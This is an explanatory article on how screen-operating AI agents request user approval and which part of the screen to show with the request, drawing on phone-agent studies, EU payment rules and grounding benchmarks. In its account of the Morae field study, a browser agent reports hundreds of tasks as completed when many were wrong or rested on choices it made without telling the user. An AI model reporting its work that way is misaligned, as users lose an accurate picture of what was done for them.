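# What a GUI agent should show before it asks for approval: part of the screen or all of it

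## How agents that operate a screen ask for approval

A GUI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by reading a screen and clicking, tapping and typing on it. GUI stands for graphical user interface, the windows, buttons and text boxes through which people use phones and computers. GUI agents on desktops are also called computer-use agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all built GUI agents. Because these agents work through the screen, they can operate apps whose developers didn't design them for agents. For example, they can book a table on a restaurant's website or answer a text message much as their users would.

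Some of those actions are hard to undo, so developers make the agent pause before certain steps and send the user an approval request. The user can then allow, refuse or change the specific action the agent is about to take. Users who have watched the agent work can judge the action from what they have seen, but those who have been doing something else depend on what the agent shows them with the request. That might be a sentence, a piece of the screen, the whole screen or a small panel that the agent draws. Screen context is the general term for whatever part or rendering of the screen comes with the request.

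### The loop and the point where it stops

Suppose a phone's owner says, "Tell Dana I can't make Thursday." The agent takes a screenshot, finds the messaging app's icon and taps it. It takes another screenshot, finds the conversation with Dana and taps that. A few rounds later, the reply box contains "Sorry, I can't make Thursday", and the next action is to tap Send. In each round, the agent looks at one screenshot and takes one action, which changes the screen for the next round.

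*Agent-Initiated Interaction in Phone UI Automation* (Kahlon, Galgani and colleagues, 2025), a Google Research study, used recordings of phone tasks in which every step pairs an observation with an action. The action is a touch or swipe at given coordinates, or typed text. The observation is a screenshot together with the accessibility tree, a structured list of the elements on the screen with their types, text, positions and nesting. Operating systems provide the tree largely for assistive software such as screen readers. For the conversation with Dana, it would contain an entry for a text field containing the draft and another for a button labeled Send.

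Most phone agents rely mainly on screenshots, according to *PriMobiBench* (2026), a benchmark of privacy leaks in such agents. Some also read the UI tree. On AndroidWorld, a standard set of phone tasks, mobile-use, which reads both, scored 84.5, and Mobile-Agent-v3, which reads only screenshots, scored 73.3. The two agents run on different AI models, so the gap doesn't measure how much the tree helps.

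Screenshots and trees both leave out the state behind the interface. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) points out that an agent with only the rendered interface can't access notification logs or background processes, for example. This limits what the agent can later show its user. If Dana moved the meeting to Friday in an email that morning, an agent that has opened only the messaging app has no record of the email and can't attach a screenshot of it to a question.

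An agent asks for approval after it chooses an action and before it carries it out. With Dana's message, the agent has decided to tap Send but hasn't done so yet. It already has the screenshot it used to choose the tap, which shows the draft in the reply box and the button beside it, so it doesn't need to take another. OpenAI described the same stopping rule in 2025 for an early computer-use model, which kept clicking, scrolling and typing until it decided that the task was complete or that it needed the user.

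### Questions, approvals and handovers

Agents also stop for reasons other than to ask permission. A clarifying question asks for information the agent lacks. Kahlon and colleagues describe a user who wants to cancel tomorrow's meeting and does not know that there are two. Similarly, if the phone's contacts include two people called Dana, "Which Dana?" is a clarifying question. "Shall I send this?" is an approval request, because the agent knows what it would do next and is waiting for a yes. If the messaging app has signed the user out and requires a password, the usual response is a handover, in which the agent stops operating the screen and the user takes over.

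Mobilerun, a service whose assistant operates phones on instructions from a chat window, separates questions from approvals in its interface. A question comes with options to tap, a text box or both. Before an action that can't be undone or costs money, the assistant announces the action in one short sentence and then shows an approval card. The job stays on hold until the user answers a question, but an approval card expires after about ten minutes. After that, the user has to send a new message before the assistant will ask again. Mobilerun gives no reason for the limit, but an obvious one for screen work in general is that the screen can change during the wait. If Dana writes again in those ten minutes, for example, an approval of the old screen may not fit the new one.

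During a handover, the user needs to see the page to log in, so designers mostly don't have to decide what to show. They focus instead on what the agent sees. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for a since-withdrawn product, describes a takeover mode in which the user controlled the agent's virtual browser to enter a password while the system captured no screenshots. This mode has been replaced by a secure form that passes the username and password to the agent's browser without exposing them to the model.

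Developers have not always used different words for these stops. In its 2025 description, OpenAI wrote that its model sought "confirmation" for entering login details and for CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. In either case, the user may have to do more than say yes before the agent can continue.

The Google study covers the questions an agent asks the user rather than its requests for approval. Kahlon and colleagues assume that the agent will carry out any instruction and has no rules of its own about when to check first. They exclude, for example, a mandatory stop before payments. Their dataset, AndroidInteraction, therefore applies to most approval requests only by analogy.

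### Working in view and out of sight

In foreground execution, the agent works on the display the user is looking at. In background execution, it works out of sight while the user does something else.

Agents have difficulty working in the background on phones because a conventional mobile operating system ties an app's lifecycle to the physical display. *AOHP* (2026), an open-source design for running agents at the level of the operating system, uses virtual displays so that an agent can use apps without taking over the phone's screen. On a Mac, OpenAI's coding agent Codex can work in several apps in the background while its user writes code, but on Windows it takes over the cursor, according to Easton's *Codex Computer Use and the In-App Browser in Practice* (2026), a developer's blog post.

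Other products move the work off the user's device. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser on a remote computer that keeps working after the user closes the laptop or switches off the phone, and pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that dots, the personal agents OpenAI launched in September 2026, each have their own computer and can make progress between conversations. Sometimes the user has not set the task. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television its owner bought weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves. The owner learns of the task at about the same time as the dot asks for approval.

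Small studies suggest that people want to do other work while an agent runs. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15 users of generative AI tools and observed three experts in computer-use agents. Twelve participants turned to other work during long or complex jobs. Most were describing chatbots and coding tools, since few computer-use agents were available in 2025, but the experts also ran their agents in the background or in the cloud. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), eight of the twelve people who tried Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft, wanted to do the same, largely because the agent was slow.

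Chang and colleagues also looked at what users find when they return to an agent that has been working in the background. The feedback was mostly text, and users struggled to tell from it what the agent had done and how the screen had changed. They relied instead on the agent's written reasoning or the final screen. A user who gets an approval request after background work is in the same position, with the added pressure that the agent is waiting.

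Kahlon and colleagues instead let the agent refer to the contents of the screen, "which the user can see", and their annotators wrote messages on that assumption. For example, when a phone's gallery opens on several suitable photographs of plants, the message is "Which picture would you like to use?" This works for someone looking at the gallery, but such messages may be impossible to answer when the agent runs in the background, because a user who gets the question as a notification, with another app open, can't see the pictures.

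OpenAI's *Use your computer with Codex* recommends the desktop feature for work that people want to leave running in the background. *Computer Use*, OpenAI's reference page for the same feature, tells users to stay present for anything that touches accounts, payments, credentials, privacy or security settings. Both pieces of advice make sense, but a user who follows the first may be away when the agent reaches a step covered by the second.

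### Four ways to show the reply to Dana

An agent working on a virtual display may reach the Send button while the phone's owner is reading a recipe. The agent then has four basic options.

An agent can ask for approval with text alone, such as "Send 'Sorry, I can't make Thursday' to Dana?" This fits in a notification and shows the recipient and wording as the agent understands them.

A region is a cropped part of the real screen. Here the natural crop is Dana's last message and the reply box below it, so the owner can see which message the draft answers. The messaging app produces the pixels, and the agent chooses only where to crop.

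The full screen is the whole visible display or app window, shown as a still image or a live view. It also shows the name at the top of the conversation, any earlier messages in view and, on a large display, perhaps a column of other people's conversations. A still image shows the screen as it was when the agent stopped, while a live view also shows a message from Dana that arrives afterwards.

A generated panel is a small interface that the agent draws instead of showing the app's own pixels. For this decision, it might show the recipient, the reply in an editable box, and buttons to send or cancel. The owner could correct the wording in the panel, which a screenshot does not allow.

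Text and panels both restate what the agent believes, so they can repeat its mistakes. If the agent has opened the conversation with the wrong Dana, its text or panel will still give the recipient as "Dana", while the app's own screen may show a surname, a photograph or an unfamiliar message that reveals the mistake.

Designers can also combine the options. *Interactive Picture-in-Picture Control Surface for Managing Background Agentic Tasks*, by Liu, Chan and colleagues, describes a floating window that appears when someone leaves a mobile browser while an agent is working in it. The window shows a live view of the page with a text summary laid over it, and the user can answer the agent's prompts there without returning to the browser. The document is a technical disclosure, a published description of an invention, and reports no tests with users.

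### What current products show

Whether the agent would ask for approval before sending the message to Dana depends on the product. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, which covers apps that people connect to the chatbot, gives sending an email or message as its first example of an action that may need additional review. For the cloud browser, OpenAI promises a confirmation before actions that could be hard to reverse or that create a real-world commitment, such as bookings and payments. Mobilerun's list of actions that always bring up an approval card consists of housekeeping on its own service, such as resetting a device or deleting a recording, and does not include sending a text message.

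Whether Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, asks for approval depends on a setting. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the agent works from a panel beside the web page, and Anthropic is replacing an older version of this panel. The newer panel starts in an automatic mode, in which Claude reviews each of its actions for safety, blocks those it finds unsafe and pauses to ask when it needs to. In this mode, Claude could well send the reply to Dana without asking. Anthropic advises users to stay close or switch to manual approval for work with real consequences, such as sending messages in their name. In manual mode, the newer panel asks before every action.

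The makers' documentation often gives little detail about what the user sees when an agent asks for approval. OpenAI states that the cloud browser asks for confirmation "in chat" but does not specify whether the request includes a picture of the page. In its safety advice, the company tells users to check "screenshots, and confirmation requests", which suggests that pictures are available somewhere in the conversation, though not necessarily with the request. Anthropic describes the buttons in the newer panel, which allow everything on the current website, allow the one action or deny it, but not what else the request shows.

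For desktop apps, OpenAI says that Codex "may also ask for permission before taking sensitive or disruptive actions", but does not describe the request. It gives far more detail about permission to use a particular app, which the user can grant once or permanently. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes similar permissions for ChatGPT, with lists of allowed apps and websites. Permission to use an app is not approval of each action in it, though the two are easy to confuse. A user who lets the agent use a messaging app has not approved a particular reply to a particular person. OpenAI makes the same point about the cloud browser, where permission to visit a site does not remove the need to review an important step on it.

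In manual mode, the older Claude panel instead asks the user to approve a plan that lists the websites Claude will use and the approach it will follow. The plan more or less has to be text, because when Claude writes it, the agent has not yet opened the conversation with Dana and has no draft to show. Once the user approves the plan, the agent works within it, but still checks with the user before steps such as downloading a file or entering sensitive information into a page.

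OpenAI documents login requests much more fully than its other requests for approval. When the cloud browser reaches a login page, a separate AI model first checks the page for signs of phishing. The user then sees the website's address and a preview of the sign-in form, and can inspect the live website before typing anything. This is close to showing part of the screen and making the full screen available on demand. OpenAI describes nothing comparable for the confirmation before a booking or a payment.

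Purchases by dots come closest to using a generated panel. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that users review the items, see the total, choose a card and then approve with a security check such as a fingerprint or Face ID. One would expect a generated panel to show these details, but Steele does not describe the layout or say whether the shop's own checkout page also appears. OpenAI expects to ask for approval less often over time. It wants to let users approve purchases in advance within limits on spending, category or period, in which case the agent will not yet have reached a checkout screen to show them.

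Agents that work in the foreground avoid much of the difficulty of choosing what to show, because the user can already see the full screen, whatever the request contains, as long as they stay on the page. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* says that the user and the agent "can see the same page" in that browser. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* recommends the side panel for going through a task on a site "step by step while you watch".

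Magentic-UI's display is the most fully documented of the systems discussed here. The agent must get the user's approval before it takes an irreversible action. One side of the window shows a running text account of the task, the plan and each action, with summaries of groups of actions. The other side shows a live, interactive view of the agent's browser and a series of screenshots from earlier in the run. Clicking an icon next to an action in the text brings up the matching screenshot. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that users can take over the browser at any time. Someone who returns from other work to approve a step can therefore consult the full screen, its history and a written account, but has to work out which part bears on the decision.

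## What a person needs to see to judge an action

Screen context is sufficient when seeing the rest of the screen would not change the user's decision. Suppose a phone agent shows a crop with only Dana's last message and a draft reply, and the user would approve sending the reply. The crop is insufficient if the user would refuse after seeing the whole conversation window, because the name at the top belongs to a different Dana.

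Whether a crop shows enough to judge an action depends on the person as well as the image. If the crop shows "Dana" but cuts off the surname, an owner with only one Dana in the phone's contacts can probably still tell who will get the message, but an owner with two might approve sending it to the wrong one.

A person can see enough of the screen to understand an action and still decide badly, because a relevant fact may not be on the screen. For example, neither a crop nor the full screen would show an email saying that a meeting has moved, or a ticked box that has scrolled out of view at the bottom of a form. If the agent has this information, it has to add it in words.

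Researchers could run the test by asking people to decide twice, once with the crop and once with the full screen. An agent can't run this test before each request, because it would need the user's decisions in advance. It needs something it can check itself, such as a list of the facts that decisions usually depend on.

### A checklist of six items

| What to check | In the reply to Dana | Where it usually is |
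|---|---|---|
| Object acted on | The message that the draft answers | The main part of the screen, often highlighted or ticked |
| Exact content | The wording of the draft | The text box or total beside the final button |
| Recipient or account | Which Dana, and which of the owner's accounts | The top of the screen, a "To" line or a small profile picture |
| Effect, and whether the user can undo it | Dana gets the message, and the owner may have a few minutes to unsend it | The button's label or a warning, but often nowhere |
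| Defaults the agent accepted | Sending now instead of at a scheduled time | Prefilled fields and ticked boxes, sometimes behind a menu |
| Alternatives the agent passed over | The other Dana in the contacts | An earlier screen, such as a list of search results |

The exact content and the final button tend to be close together, so a crop around the button usually includes both. But it can easily leave out the recipient's name, which may be at the opposite edge of the screen. The alternatives are often on a screen the agent has already left, so even a full screenshot taken at the time of the request may not include them. In that case, the agent would have to show an earlier screenshot or list the alternatives in words.

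Few requests need all six items, but an item can still be needed even if the user's instruction mentioned it. The user needs to compare what they asked for with what the agent has found or typed, and they can't do that if the request only repeats the instruction.

### Questions that repeat the user's words

In an example from *InquireMobile* (Ai, Bu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba, a user tells the agent to delete the third photo in an album. The agent selects the photo and, before tapping Delete, asks whether the user is sure about deleting the third photo shown in the album. The user replies that they meant the fourth, and the agent taps Cancel.

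The question works well enough for someone looking at the album, but a user who gets it as a notification sees only their own instruction repeated. If they wrongly believe that the photo they want to delete is the third, they will say yes. They could also miss a mistake by the agent, for example if it counts from the oldest photo and they count from the newest. Showing the picture grid with the selected photo marked solves both problems because the user can recognize the photo without counting. A crop of the selected photo alone might be enough for the user to refuse, but they would need to see its neighbors to point to the right one.

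In another of the paper's examples, the agent's question leaves out the exact content. The task is to send 200 yuan to a family group on the messaging app WeChat as a "red envelope", a digital gift of money. The agent asks whether the user would like to send a red envelope "of this amount" to the group. The amount appears only on the screen. If the agent had typed 2,000 yuan by mistake, the same question would still have been accurate.

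Ai and colleagues trained their model, InquireMobile, on questions of this kind. They collected 80,345 screenshots from unscripted use of Android phones. Annotators picked out 975 screens on which an agent should involve the user and wrote a task to fit each one. OpenAI's GPT-4o then drafted a reason for stopping and a question, which the annotators kept, edited or rewrote. In 571 cases, the agent needed to find out what the user wanted, for example because the instruction was ambiguous or a pop-up had appeared. Another 145 concerned privacy and security, such as logins. Only 52 were purely about risks such as payments and deletions, and the rest combined several reasons or fitted no category.

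A small model that reads both images and text first learned to imitate the annotated responses, then was trained with reinforcement learning. In the second stage, it produced several responses to each example and was rewarded for using the right format, choosing the right type of action and getting the details right. The details were the screen location for a tap and, for a question to the user, how closely the wording overlapped with the reference question. The model is therefore rewarded for reproducing "of this amount" when the reference says so, and gets no extra reward for stating the figure instead. The questions were also text only, so the model did not learn to choose a picture to go with them.

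On 190 test instructions in Chinese and English, InquireMobile asked a correct question at an appropriate time in 52.6% of cases, compared with 5.8% for the best of the other models scored on this measure. A version trained only by imitation reached 27.9%, but it often asked for confirmation when it didn't need to. The fully trained model completed only 7.9% of the tasks, and about 200 people recruited in places such as stations and shopping malls gave it an average satisfaction rating of 2.25 out of 5. The 52.6% figure doesn't measure whether someone away from the phone could have answered the agent's questions.

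### The minimum display for EU payments

For many electronic payments in the EU, the law requires the payment provider to tell the payer two of the six items: the exact content, which here is the amount, and the recipient. Under Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, this applies when a bank or other provider uses strong customer authentication for a remote payment. Strong customer authentication checks that the payer is who they claim to be, using at least two independent kinds of evidence, such as possession of a phone and a fingerprint.

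The provider must also generate an authentication code specific to that amount and payee, which becomes invalid if either changes. It must protect the information it displays to the payer from tampering, so that nobody can show one amount and charge another. These requirements tie the payer's approval to what the payer saw.

A GUI agent's approval request has no such tie unless the developer builds one. For example, a user might approve a screenshot of a €90 hotel booking, and the price might rise to €110 before the agent taps the button. The developer could apply the same principle by having the agent reread the amount and recipient just before it acts, and ask again if either has changed.

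Article 5 binds payment providers, not the makers of GUI agents. It does not mention the item, the delivery address or whether the payment will recur, all of which a buyer might want to know. Someone who sees that €12.99 will go to a streaming service may not realize that the payment is monthly.

In *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, a questioner told the European Banking Authority (EBA), which answers questions about how to apply the rules, that it would be impractical to show the payer every payee in a large batch during authentication. The EBA answered that the payer should be able to check the list if they wish. The code must still be linked to every payee in the batch. For a company paying 300 suppliers, the list can be available on request instead of filling the approval screen.

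The EU is replacing the payments law behind this regulation. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on the new legislation on October 29, 2026, by 27 votes to 0. Parliament still had to vote on it when Berryman (2026) wrote *Two EU sites, two clocks* at the start of November.

### Effects and whether the user can undo them

A Send button looks the same whether the app lets people retract messages for two minutes, for a day or not at all. The effect of an action is therefore the item that an accurate screenshot is least likely to show.

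In *From Interaction to Impact*, an Apple study, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) classified the effects of actions in mobile apps. They drafted a taxonomy and revised it in four workshops with 12 experts in language models, user interfaces and AI safety. The final taxonomy has 10 general categories, divided into 35 specific ones. The general categories cover the user's intent and the action's impact on the interface, the user and other people. They also cover whether someone can reverse the action, what remains after a reversal, what happens if the action is repeated, whether outside conditions change its effect, whether the user can verify that it worked, and when its effects appear.

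The researchers began with three degrees of reversibility, but the experts found these too simple. The final version distinguishes five cases:

- The user can undo the action at once in a single step, such as switching off dark mode.
- Undoing it takes several steps, as when someone restores a deleted account after proving that it is theirs.
- Undoing it takes several steps within a time limit. Some messaging apps, for instance, allow about two minutes to retract a message.
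- The difficulty depends on the stage. A customer can simply cancel an order before it ships, but has to return the goods afterwards.
- Only someone else can undo it, such as customer service staff.

Some effects of an action can also remain after it is reversed. An edit to a shared document stays in its history after the author reverts it, and the workshop experts noted that people can't "unsee" sensitive information they have received. For the reply to Dana, "You can unsend this for two minutes" would therefore be more informative than "This can be undone", though Dana may read the message before it is unsent. An agent would usually have to get such details from its knowledge of the app and put them in words.

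Zhang and colleagues then tested whether models could judge such effects. Fifteen participants recorded 250 sequences of actions in common apps, focusing on those they would be uncomfortable leaving to an agent. Annotators rated an action's impact as minimal if the agent could safely go ahead without them, moderate if they would want to confirm the action or receive a summary first, and significant if they would want to take over. For moderate impact, the researchers gave the example of showing the contents of a shopping cart before a purchase.

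Annotators rated 49.3% of the 209 usable sequences as having moderate impact and 23.9% as having significant impact. Those shares are high because the participants were looking for consequential actions. In a sample from AndroidControl, a dataset of more ordinary phone tasks, 7.8% had at least moderate impact.

The most accurate of the five models, a version of GPT-4 that could read screenshots, matched the annotators' impact level in 58.37% of cases when given the taxonomy, worked examples and instructions to reason step by step. A program that always answered "moderate" would have scored 49.3%. The models often overestimated the impact of harmless actions. GPT-4, for example, rated clearing a calculator's empty history as significant. Accuracy in classifying the type of reversibility ranged from 46.56% to 67.13%, depending on the model and the prompt.

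These models date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable. However, people also found reversibility hard to classify. The first two annotators of each sequence agreed on its overall impact 95% of the time but on its reversibility only 55.5%. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore reflect uncertain labels. It seems safer for an approval request to state the specific fact, such as a two-minute limit, than to label the action "reversible".

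### Defaults the agent accepted

Forms come with many settings already filled in, and an agent that mentioned each one would be tiresome. AndroidInteraction, the Google dataset, gives some idea of which settings people think are worth asking about.

Kahlon and colleagues asked two annotators to imagine that they were operating a phone for someone who couldn't, much like remote technical support. The annotators went through recorded tasks, marked the step at which they would contact the user, wrote the message, and scored how necessary it was from 1 to 5. The dataset has 772 episodes, each a recording of one task, and a total of 3,605 steps in more than 250 apps. The annotators saw a need to contact the user in 27.5% of the episodes and about 6% of the steps.

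A request for the user's current password scored 5, because the agent can't change the password without it. Asking whether to add a subject to an email scored 3, because the agent could send it with the line blank. When a download was about to go to the phone's usual Downloads folder, "Would you like to use this folder?" scored 1, the level for questions that may annoy some users. Some questions are still worth asking when there is a default. If someone says "set a timer", the researchers consider it sensible to ask for how long, even when the app suggests a duration, but unreasonable to ask whether the timer should have a name.

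These judgments are partly subjective. On 200 episodes that both annotators labeled, their agreement about when to ask was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When both saw a need to ask, their messages always meant the same thing, and their necessity scores were strongly correlated.

The messages depend on the visible screen to different degrees. The one about the email's subject makes sense in a notification, but the user can't tell which folder "this folder" means without seeing its name. "From which London station would you like to depart?" falls in between, because the user knows what the agent needs but not which stations the app offers. For the two meetings, the researchers would accept a question that gives either their names or their times. Both versions state the alternatives, so the user could answer without seeing the calendar.

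Kahlon and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5, a Google model from 2024, on deciding when to ask. The best versions scored 0.25 on F1, a measure that combines the share of necessary questions a model asks with the share of its questions that are necessary. A perfect score is 1, and a model that asked at every step would get 0.1. One of the best versions, which read both screenshots and the accessibility tree, asked at 62% of the steps that needed a question, but only 16% of its questions were necessary. About half of the unnecessary ones were requests for confirmation.

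One of the researchers compared the model's messages with the annotators' at the steps where the model was right to stop. Among the best versions, 74% of the messages were equivalent when the model had only the accessibility tree, and 91.3% when it had only screenshots. Seeing the screen apparently helped the model phrase the question. But the researcher judged the messages in the context of the episode, and the annotators had written theirs for users who could see the screen, so a message like "Would you like to use this folder?" would pass even without the folder's name.

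### Alternatives the agent passed over

In a sample of 100 interactions from AndroidInteraction, 74 asked the user to choose from a limited set, such as product sizes or file formats. When an agent makes such a choice itself, the final screen may not show the other options. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how often this happens to people who can't easily see the screen.

Four blind and low-vision people used a browser agent for a week on everyday tasks such as shopping, booking travel and editing documents. They gave it 638 instructions and questions, and the agent reported 484 tasks as completed. The researchers found that it had completed only 189 of them correctly and had plainly failed at 113. The remaining 182, more than a third of the reported completions, involved a preference that the user had not stated and the agent had not asked about.

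In 107 of those cases, the instruction was incomplete, and the agent typically left a field empty or at its default. For example, a user might give the departure and arrival airports but not the date or class of travel. In the other 75, several options fit the instruction and the agent picked one. One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent chose one of several at the same price without mentioning that others had different flavors or better ratings.

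In follow-up interviews, Peng and colleagues found that in 95% of the situations where the agent had acted without asking for clarification, participants never realized there were other valid options. One said that without the interview, "I wouldn't know there were several choices at the same price." The percentage is rough because it comes from only four people. Participants could consult a step-by-step log of the agent's actions and reasoning, but such a log doesn't necessarily list the alternatives.

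The researchers then built Morae, an agent that pauses at such points and presents the options in a panel it generates. Ten other blind and low-vision people tried it alongside OpenAI's Operator (an early browser agent) and an updated version of the agent from the field study. Across nine tasks with each agent, they made an average of 4.03 choices that matched their preferences with Morae, 2.98 with Operator and 1.92 with the updated agent. Their choices were also more varied with Morae, which suggests that knowing the alternatives changed some of their decisions. Morae differed from the other agents in several ways, including audio feedback, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of listing the options.

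Sighted users can look for alternatives only if the page is in front of them. If an agent asked "Add this sparkling water to the cart?" and showed an accurate picture of the bottle and its price, a sighted user who was away from the screen would be equally unaware of the other flavors.

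## How the agent finds and crops the relevant region

An agent about to tap Send already has the button's location. To show the user a useful part of the screen, it also has to work out which nearby elements matter. One workable procedure combines techniques developers already use to test websites, share screens and help AI models read what is on a screen.

### From the button to the crop

The agent starts by finding the target of the pending action in the accessibility tree. If it has chosen a point to tap, it looks for the smallest element whose boundaries contain that point, which in the messaging app is the Send button. It then climbs the tree, from the button to the container around it and on to the next container out. It stops at the smallest one that holds what the user needs to check, such as the wording and the recipient. A simple conversation screen might have these levels:

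| Level | What it contains | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Send button | The button's label | The draft, Dana's message and the recipient |
| Reply row | The draft and the button | Dana's message and the recipient |
| Conversation | Recent messages, the draft and the button | The recipient |
| Window | All of the above and the header | Nothing, but it may include other people's conversations |

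The agent can find some items by searching each container for text it already knows, such as the draft it has just typed. The recipient is harder to identify because the tree contains the text at the top of the screen but usually doesn't label it as the recipient. Either the AI model has to infer this, or a developer has to write a rule, such as always including the header in a crop from a messaging app.

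Suppose Dana asked "Are we still on for Thursday?" in a group with four other people, and the agent stops climbing at the conversation. The crop shows her question, the draft "Sorry, I can't make Thursday" and the Send button. It may look identical to a private chat because it leaves out the header, which reads "Dana, Priya and 3 others". The phone's owner might be happy to tell Dana but not the whole group, or might word the message differently for the group. Some apps print the sender's name above each message in a group, but an owner in a hurry could easily miss that.

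Climbing one more level would bring in the header, but also everything else in the window. It's usually better to crop the header separately and place it above the crop of the conversation, with a visible gap so the owner can tell that something between them was left out. The same method works for a small account picture in a far corner of the screen.

The agent then adds a small margin on each side, so that the crop doesn't cut through a letter or leave out a warning printed just under a text box. It also marks the button it is going to press, for example with an outline. Some agents already use similar marks on the screenshots they read. *MobiBench* (2025), a benchmark for phone agents, describes a technique called Set-of-Marks, which takes the positions of elements from the tree and draws numbered labels over them. In an approval request, the outline should go at the exact coordinates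 the agent will tap, so that the user can notice if the agent means to press Send but its coordinates fall on the icon for attaching a photo.

Finally, the agent captures the screen again just before it asks, because the app may have changed while the agent was choosing what to show.

Playwright, a tool for controlling web browsers, can already make the basic crop. It scrolls a given element into view and takes a screenshot clipped to the element's size and position. It can also freeze animations and cover chosen elements with a solid box, which is one way to hide private content. If the element has disappeared from the page, Playwright returns an error, and the agent could then look at the page again before asking for approval. The automatic scrolling needs some care because it can push other elements out of view.

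Playwright's *Screenshots* describes a tool that lets AI agents capture the visible part of the page, a single element or the full scrollable page. The agents choose what to click from a separate structured snapshot, and the documentation describes screenshots as "for looking at, not for acting on". Such an agent may have no screenshot when it reaches the Send button, so it would have to take one to show the user.

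### How the width of the crop affects legibility

A user may get an approval request on a phone while the agent works on a desktop computer. If the image fills the width of the phone's screen, the size of the text in it follows from a simple formula:

text size on the phone = original text size × phone width ÷ image width

Phone designers measure sizes in points, each covering several physical pixels on a modern phone. When a phone 390 points wide shows a full desktop screen 1,920 pixels wide, 14-pixel text shrinks to 14 × 390 ÷ 1,920, or about 2.8 points, which hardly anyone could read. If the agent crops the screenshot to a region 600 pixels wide, the same text appears at about 9 points, which is small but legible.

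Users can zoom in on the full screenshot, but to restore the text to 9 points, they have to enlarge it until only 600 pixels of its width fit on the phone. In effect, they have to find and crop the relevant region themselves.

Margins and distant items also widen the crop, which makes the text smaller. A margin of 40 pixels on each side of the 600-pixel region reduces the text to about 8 points. If the account picture is in the far corner of a desktop screen, a single rectangle around both the picture and the reply box might be 1,800 pixels wide, which reduces the text to 3 points. Two separate crops, one above the other, keep the text at 9 points.

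On high-resolution displays, Playwright can save a screenshot with every physical pixel, which makes the image at least twice as large. The text then stays sharp when the user zooms in, but it doesn't look any bigger before they zoom. If the agent is working on a virtual phone display, the full screen is already about the right width for the user's phone, so cropping improves legibility much less.

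### When there is no usable tree

Agents can't always get an accessibility tree. *MobiBench* gives the examples of iOS apps and web views (web pages displayed inside an app), where agents may have to work from the pixels alone. Even when a tree exists, it may not help much. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *MMBench-GUI* that trees vary between platforms and are prone to noise.

The agent can instead give a screenshot to a vision model and ask for a bounding box, a rectangle around the relevant control or region. Researchers call the task of finding an element from a description "grounding". They usually test it by asking for a single point, which counts as correct if it falls inside the target's bounding box. *GUI-Lens* (2026), a method in which a general-purpose model zooms in through smaller and smaller crops, uses this measure on most of its tests.

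On ordinary screens, the best models rarely choose the wrong place to click. In *Right Click, Wrong Box* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the strongest openly available models tested scored 93% to 96% on ScreenSpot-v2, a standard set of phone, desktop and web screenshots. Professional software is harder because its toolbars are crowded. *Seg2Click* (2026), a model that predicts which pixels to click, scored 94.1% on ScreenSpot-v2 but only 55.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which covers professional software. Other systems have scored much higher on ScreenSpot-Pro. *GroundCascade* (2026), which also uses predictions from additional models, reached 85.3%, and a table of published results in *MHVF* (2026) lists 87.9% for *GUI-Lens* with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some models are still less accurate on small icons. *GroundAnything* (2026) scored 95.6% on ScreenSpot-v2 but 71.9% on icons in computer-aided design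 programs.

Most requests to send a message or pay for something come from ordinary screens, so the higher figures are more relevant to them. But accuracy can be lower on working websites. Yuan and colleagues tested three models on their own copies of a code-hosting site and an online shop. When the instructions quoted the text on the target, the models clicked inside the right box 80% to 82% of the time on the code site and 90% to 91% in the shop. Accuracy fell by another 10 to 16 points when the researchers rewrote the instructions as tasks a user might give. This matters for cropping because an agent looking for "the people who will get this message" has no known label to search for, unlike when it looks for the Send button.

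In about a fifth of the misses on the code site and a third of those in the shop, the model had clicked a different element that did the same thing. Yuan and colleagues argue that such clicks should count as correct, but they could still be errors when used to choose a crop. For example, a product's name may appear as a link to the product both in the navigation trail at the top of a shop's page and in the title further down, but a crop around the title is much more likely to include the price.

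A worse error can occur when the target isn't on the screen. Xie, Fei and colleagues warn in *T2T Technical Report* (2026) that grounding models may invent coordinates for an absent or covered element based on where such elements usually are. For example, a model looking for a missing close button may point to a corner because close buttons tend to be there. An agent that trusted these coordinates would show the user a neatly outlined crop of the wrong part of the screen.

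Accuracy figures don't always reflect how a model handles requests whose target is absent. *GroundCascade* scored 88.4% on a set of desktop screenshots called OSWorld-G-Refined, but that figure excludes the 54 of 564 requests with absent targets. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) gives an overall score of 80.1% on VenusBench-GD, which includes impossible instructions that the model should refuse. Xie and colleagues, who were extracting training examples from video tutorials, had their system check whether each target was present and discard any coordinates it couldn't verify. A GUI agent could run a similar check and show the full screen when the check fails.

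All of these scores measure pointing. Cropping is more demanding because every edge has to be in the right place, while a click works almost anywhere on a button. If the left edge is slightly too far to the right, "12,000 yuan" can become "2,000 yuan". The crop also has to contain the right items, which point-in-box tests don't measure. A model could find the Send button every time and still leave the group conversation's header out of the crop.

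### Content that the screen does not show

A reply box may show only the last three lines of a long draft, so even with a full screenshot, the user could approve a message without seeing how it begins. On a checkout page, a collapsed "Delivery options" section can hide that the shop has selected express delivery.

A full-page capture includes what is further down the page, but not the contents of closed menus. If a box scrolls separately from the page, Playwright's picture of it includes only the part currently in view. The agent can open the menu or scroll through the box and take several captures. It can also quote the hidden text if the tree contains it, but some apps create the entries in a long list only as the user scrolls to them, so the tree lacks them until then. For a long draft, the agent should read the text back from the reply box rather than repeat what it meant to type, because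 the app may have corrected a word or cut off the end.

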